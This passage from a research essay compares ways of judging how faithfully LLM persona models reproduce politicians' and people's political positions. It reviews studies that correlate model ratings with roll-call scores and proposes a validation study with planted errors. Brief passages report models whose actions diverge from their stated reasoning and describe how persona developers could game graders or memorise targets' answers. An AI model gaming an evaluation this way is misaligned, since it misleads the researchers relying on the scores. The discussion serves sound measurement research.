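P(the model picks senator i over senator j) = logistic(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here s is a senator's position. The formula is an IRT model with a discrimination of one, in which the other senator's position replaces the cutpoint. The resulting positions correlated with DW-NOMINATE scores at 0.967 across the whole Senate, but at only 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Randomness in ChatGPT's answers can't explain the lower figures, because the results of three runs of the whole exercise correlated with one another at 0.997 or more.

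Other early studies used different methods and got similar results. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 a list of senators and asked it to score each one, then repeated this with the list shuffled to average out the effect of order. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, had models rate individual tweets by senators, without giving the senators' names, on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They then averaged the ratings of 100 tweets for each senator. With the best models, these averages correlated with vote-based positions at above 0.90.

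### Why the overall figures are so high

The overall correlations are high mainly because Democrats and Republicans are so far apart. Suppose the parties are the same size, and on both measures the gap between their averages is D times the standard deviation within a party. If the correlation within each party is r, then:

overall correlation = (r + D²/4) / (1 + D²/4)

With D = 6, a within-party correlation of 0.65 gives an overall correlation of 0.965. Even if, within each party, the ratings were unrelated to the votes, the overall correlation would be 0.90. A rater who knew only each senator's party, and gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another, would reach 0.95.

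The within-party figure matters more for persona models, because a persona usually has the same party as its target. A correlation of 0.649 means the ratings account for about 42% of the variation in Republican senators' vote-based positions.

Correlations also fall within parties when people provide the benchmark. GPT-4o's ratings of individual tweets correlated with the average ratings of human volunteers at 0.92 overall, but at 0.68 for Democrats' tweets and 0.66 for Republicans'. The human averages were reliable enough to allow correlations of about 0.9 within each party, so noise in them doesn't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues found a close match between votes and expert ratings in Europe, but they too were comparing parties, so their result doesn't show that ratings can distinguish between members of the same party.

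### When the rating and the votes disagree

Ratings may still be accurate when their within-party correlation with vote-based positions is low. ChatGPT placed Bernie Sanders at the far left, which most observers would consider more accurate than his vote-based position, since protest votes shift that position towards the centre. It also ranked Chuck Grassley as the 8th most conservative senator, while DW-NOMINATE ranked him 48th. Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences reflect how vocally Republicans supported Donald Trump and his nominees, which roll-call votes don't capture.

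They also compared ChatGPT's ratings with scores based on campaign donations and on the judgements of 1,110 political activists. Controlling for the other measures, the ratings had a partial correlation of 0.62 with the activists' judgements, 0.44 with votes and 0.30 with donations. The ratings therefore seem to reflect senators' reputations more than their votes. A grader who relies on general knowledge of a famous target may likewise be checking whether a persona fits the target's reputation.

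Votes are also an imperfect standard. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) combines positions based on votes, donations and policy platforms, and finds that moderate legislators vote against their party much more often than extreme ones. Among Democrats, donation-based scores alone show no such relationship, and the relationship with platform-based scores is less than a third as strong as with vote-based NOMINATE scores. But NOMINATE has an advantage here, because it calculates moderation from the same kind of votes that show how often legislators oppose their party. A fair comparison of fidelity measures needs to test them on choices that none of them has used.

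### Newer models know the order better than the distances

In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked language models to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). They compared the answers with positions from a two-parameter IRT model fitted to 1,000 votes. The table shows the average error and rank correlation.

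| | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 plus data on members' parties and committees, three examples | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Each party's average position | 0.30 | 0.97 |

Showing GPT-5 three members with their scores reduced its errors but left the rank correlation unchanged. The examples seem to have improved only its use of the scale.

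The party average beat every model in the main comparison. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers calculated it from the scores that the models had to predict. But anyone with access to the votes can calculate it, so a persona model of a Swiss politician should have to beat it. The models also placed Social Democrats too far to the right. For example, GPT-5 gave a 6.5 to a member whose votes put them at 9.0.

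Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, separated order from distance more directly. They asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos, which trained coders had already measured. When the models had to name which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When they had to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, less than the 37.9% they would have scored by always giving the same answer.

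The models mostly erred by overstating how much priority parties gave an issue. They rated an issue as a moderate or major priority 72.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% in the coded data. Even so, the order implied by their wrong placements was about as accurate as the order they gave when asked directly. The study measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not which side they took, so the result may not apply to left-right positions. It fits the Swiss finding that models can order politicians well and still misjudge the distances between them.

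All these studies rate politicians, and none grades a persona model, which is a different task. A rater can recognise Bernie Sanders from training data but has no such knowledge of an anonymous survey respondent. A persona's grader also has to judge the difference between two sets of answers, which may be small if both come from the same party.

### What each measure picks up

An ideal point distance shows which way a persona is wrong and by how much, while a rubric score of 3 out of 5 shows neither. A grader could instead place the persona and the target separately on a left-right scale, and the researcher could subtract one position from the other. If graders exaggerate both positions by the same amount, the errors would cancel. Another option, suggested by the evidence on order and distance, is to ask graders which of two personas is closer to the target and scale the answers with the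 Bradley-Terry model.

Only a rubric can give credit for reasons, because agreement and ideal points use only the answers. A rubric can also reward tone, but researchers measuring values should keep tone separate. *Back in Style* (2026) proposes measuring a persona's style with techniques from authorship attribution, which identify writers by their habits of wording and need no grader. It also cites a role-recognition test in which the best language model judge was right about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people.

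Rubrics and ratings can also cover issues that have never come to a vote. Most sessions of Congress hold no votes on gun control, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT judge which of two senators was more likely to support it. Sanders, the most liberal senator on their general scale, was in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. The scores also helped predict votes on a 2022 gun safety law passed after the model's training data ended. A survey can cover new issues too, but someone has to write the questions and collect answers from the target.

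Free text can sometimes be scored without a rubric. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham 2023) used a language model to label about 425,000 tweets and newsletter sentences from 433 members of Congress by the position each expressed. An IRT model then turned the labels into ideal points, which correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.95. For a persona model, a grader could label only whether each answer supports or opposes a proposal, and an ideal point model could compute the scores from those labels. This keeps the direction and size of errors but still discards the reasons given in the answers.

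Burnham also shows how much the choice of statements matters. When he included statements about the parties and their leaders, the Squad looked more moderate than most people would expect, because its members often criticise Democratic leaders. He argues that DW-NOMINATE succeeds at measuring which party the Squad's members vote with but fails at measuring how extreme their policies are. The choice of statements matters for personas too, because a faithful persona of a legislator who rebels against their party should reproduce both their policy positions and their rebellion.

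Unlike an ideal point, a single grade comes without a standard error, although several graders and repeated answers can supply one.

Grading with a rubric is cheap when a language model does it. Le Mens and Gallego paid $1.50 for GPT-4 to rate 900 tweets and £1,626 for people to rate them. Most of the cost of estimating an ideal point comes from collecting enough human answers to calibrate the items. Those answers already exist for legislators, but collecting them for a new questionnaire could cost far more than the grading. Measuring agreement avoids this cost because it requires only the target's answers.

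Developers can also game each measure. They could train a persona to please a particular grader, for example by using the target's favourite phrases. Matching an ideal point can be even easier, because a persona can come close by giving the right number of right-wing answers on randomly chosen questions, though its person fit would usually be poor. Agreement is hard to fake on questions the developer hasn't seen, but easy to fake if the target's answers are public and the persona has memorised them.

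### A persona that sounds right and votes wrong

Suppose a senator has built her career on opposing government debt. Her persona model's responses describe the burden on future generations, use her phrases and include a pledge to reject any bill that adds to the deficit. But when given 20 spending bills one at a time, the model finds something worthwhile in most of them and rejects only eight. The senator rejected 18, including those eight.

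The persona's votes match the senator's on ten of the 20 bills, though a grader who read only its statements would rate it highly. If every bill has a cutpoint of zero and a discrimination of 2, and a no vote is the right-wing answer, the senator's position is 1.10 and the persona's is −0.20. The gap of 1.30 has a standard error of about 0.44, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A language model's choices can conflict with its assigned persona or with its own questionnaire answers. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) had models carry out computer tasks while playing a persona. In one task, they played someone sceptical of social media who was choosing apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task competently but installed photo-sharing and public feed apps. In Barmettler's Swiss study, models without personas took one side on a questionnaire and another in referenda.

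*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that preparing personas with scenarios raised their scores on tests of behaviour but lowered them on tests of attitudes. A grader using a rubric can catch the senator's persona if it sees the persona's votes as well as its statements, so the problem is what the grader reads rather than grading itself.

### A persona that votes right for the wrong reasons

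Suppose a libertarian senator votes against ten bills that would send weapons to foreign governments, because she thinks the country should stay out of other people's wars. Her persona also votes against all ten, but on the grounds that the money should be spent on schools at home. They agree on 100% of the votes, and their ideal points on these ten items are identical. But a grader with access to the senator's speeches could see that she would reject the persona's reasoning.

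The difference affects votes on some bills. If a bill sent the weapons at no cost to taxpayers, the senator would still vote no, but the persona would no longer object. If a bill moved the money to schools, the persona would vote yes and the senator, who opposes most federal spending, would vote no. An analyst can therefore detect some wrong reasons from votes alone by including items on which those reasons lead to different answers from the senator's.

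*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) includes a similar test in its definition of "reasoning fidelity". A faithful simulation should revise its beliefs predictably when circumstances change. Researchers could test a persona this way by changing one fact in a bill and comparing the persona's new vote with the target's.

Such a test is more convincing than reading the persona's explanation, because the explanation may not be what determines the vote. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied language models playing poker. The models' actions almost always matched their stated conclusions, but those conclusions didn't always follow from their reasoning. A model could state a rule based on its chances of winning, do the calculation correctly, and then settle on a more cautious decision. A rubric that rewards good reasons could therefore reward reasoning that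 had no effect on the vote.

This case doesn't matter for forecasting votes, since the reasons involved never change a vote, but it does matter if the persona is meant to speak for the senator in a debate, because it would be defending views she doesn't hold.

### A study that could settle the comparison

The study needs targets whose values are known as well as possible. Suppose 200 people vote on 150 policy proposals and explain their votes on 30 of them, then repeat both tasks two weeks later. Fifty proposals go into the persona's prompt, 50 are used to score the personas, and 50 are held out for the final test. Another 1,000 people vote on the same proposals so that the analyst can calibrate them.

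Legislators would make a useful second group because their votes have real consequences. Researchers could build their personas from legislative records, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) does for Swiss lawmakers. The held-out votes would have to be newer than the language model's training data. Legislators can't cast the same vote twice, but researchers could estimate their consistency by comparing two halves of each legislator's record.

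Real persona models have unknown errors, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure has detected the right one. The study should therefore begin with a copy known to be faithful, namely the target's own answers from the second session, and introduce errors deliberately:

- One issue reversed: the copy takes the opposite side on every proposal about, say, immigration.
- All positions moderated: the copy answers as someone halfway between the target and the centre would.
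- Random noise: each answer has a one-in-five chance of being reversed.
- Wrong reasons: the answers stay the same, but the explanations appeal to values the target rejects.

A language model would write or lightly rewrite all the explanations, so that graders couldn't spot the faithful copy by its style. People should then check that the flawed explanations contain the intended errors. For *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests graders with matched correct and deliberately flawed responses, people reviewed a sample of 100 and found the intended error in 88. The researchers revised the other 12. The study should also include ordinary persona models, whose errors may be less clear-cut than planted ones.

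Each copy would get an agreement score, an ideal point distance with person fit, and a rubric score. For a fair test of the rubric, graders should see some of the target's own explanations. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) similarly gives its grader reference material from replies written by social media influencers, because language models may know little about obscure people. This material comes only from replies that the persona model hasn't seen.

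### What the planted errors should look like

Some results are predictable. Suppose the target's position is 1 and yes is always the right-wing answer. The 50 scoring items have a discrimination of 2, with ten at each cutpoint from −2 to 2. They cover five issues, each with the same mix of cutpoints. The table shows the average result for each copy, with immigration as the reversed issue.

| Copy | Agreement | Agreement on immigration | Gap from target | Person fit |
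|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 81% | 81% | 0 | Normal |
| One issue reversed | 68% | 19% | 0.40 | Very poor |
| All positions moderated | 79% | 79% | 0.50 | Normal |
| Random noise | 68% | 68% | 0.40 | Very poor |
| Wrong reasons | 81% | 81% | 0 | Normal |

The faithful copy agrees with the target only 81% of the time because people don't always repeat their answers. Moderating every position lowers agreement by two percentage points, since most items aren't close enough to the target's position for the answer to change. Reversing one issue and adding random noise each reverse a fifth of the answers, so they have the same effect on overall agreement, position and person fit, and can be told apart only by the results for separate issues.

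The researchers could compare measures that use different units by checking how often each one gives a faithful copy a better score than a flawed copy of the same target. Guessing would be right half the time. By a rough calculation, agreement would be right about 61% of the time for the moderated copy and 95% for the noisy one. Ideal point distance would be right about 78% of the time for the moderated copy and 70% for the noisy one. Adding person fit would make the noisy copy easy to detect, since its fit would typically be about six standard deviations below the expected value.

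Neither measure could detect the copy with the wrong reasons. A grader probably could, but it is harder to predict how well graders would detect the other errors. They might notice more moderate wording in an explanation even when the vote stays the same, for example if the copy proposes to "review" a programme that the target wants to abolish. They might also miss a reversed position on an issue if the copy defends it in the target's usual manner.

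### Predicting held-out choices

Detecting planted errors is useful only if those errors affect later choices, so the researchers should also check how well each score predicts a copy's performance on the 50 held-out proposals. They should report three measures of performance, because the choice of measure could determine which score predicts best. Counting matching answers favours raw agreement, which is the same count on different items. Comparing the total number of right-wing answers favours ideal point distance. Changing a fact in each proposal and asking everyone again favours a rubric that scores reasons.

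A single overall result could also hide important failures. Wang and colleagues found that digital twins closely reproduced people's average response in a well-known framing experiment, but the twins' answers gave almost no information about which individuals differed from that average. The twins distinguished between individuals best in another experiment, but there they got the direction of the average effect wrong.

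The personas should also answer twice, because a persona that changes its answers at random can't be a reliable copy. *PICon* (2026) included this kind of retest when it questioned eight persona models and 63 people.

Raw agreement would be the best measure if adding the other scores did not improve its predictions. Researchers could then skip the calibration and the graders, but they should still break agreement down by issue.

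Ideal points would be the better measure if, among personas with the same agreement, those with smaller distances and better person fit more closely matched their targets' choices on held-out proposals. The strongest evidence would come from held-out proposals whose cutpoints differ from those of the scoring items, such as much more radical proposals. A persona more moderate than its target would make few errors on the scoring items but many on these proposals, and its distance from the target should predict those errors.

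The rubric would be the best measure if its scores predicted answers to the altered proposals, or to proposals on new issues, better than the other measures did, and if it scored the faithful copies higher than stereotyped personas of the same targets.
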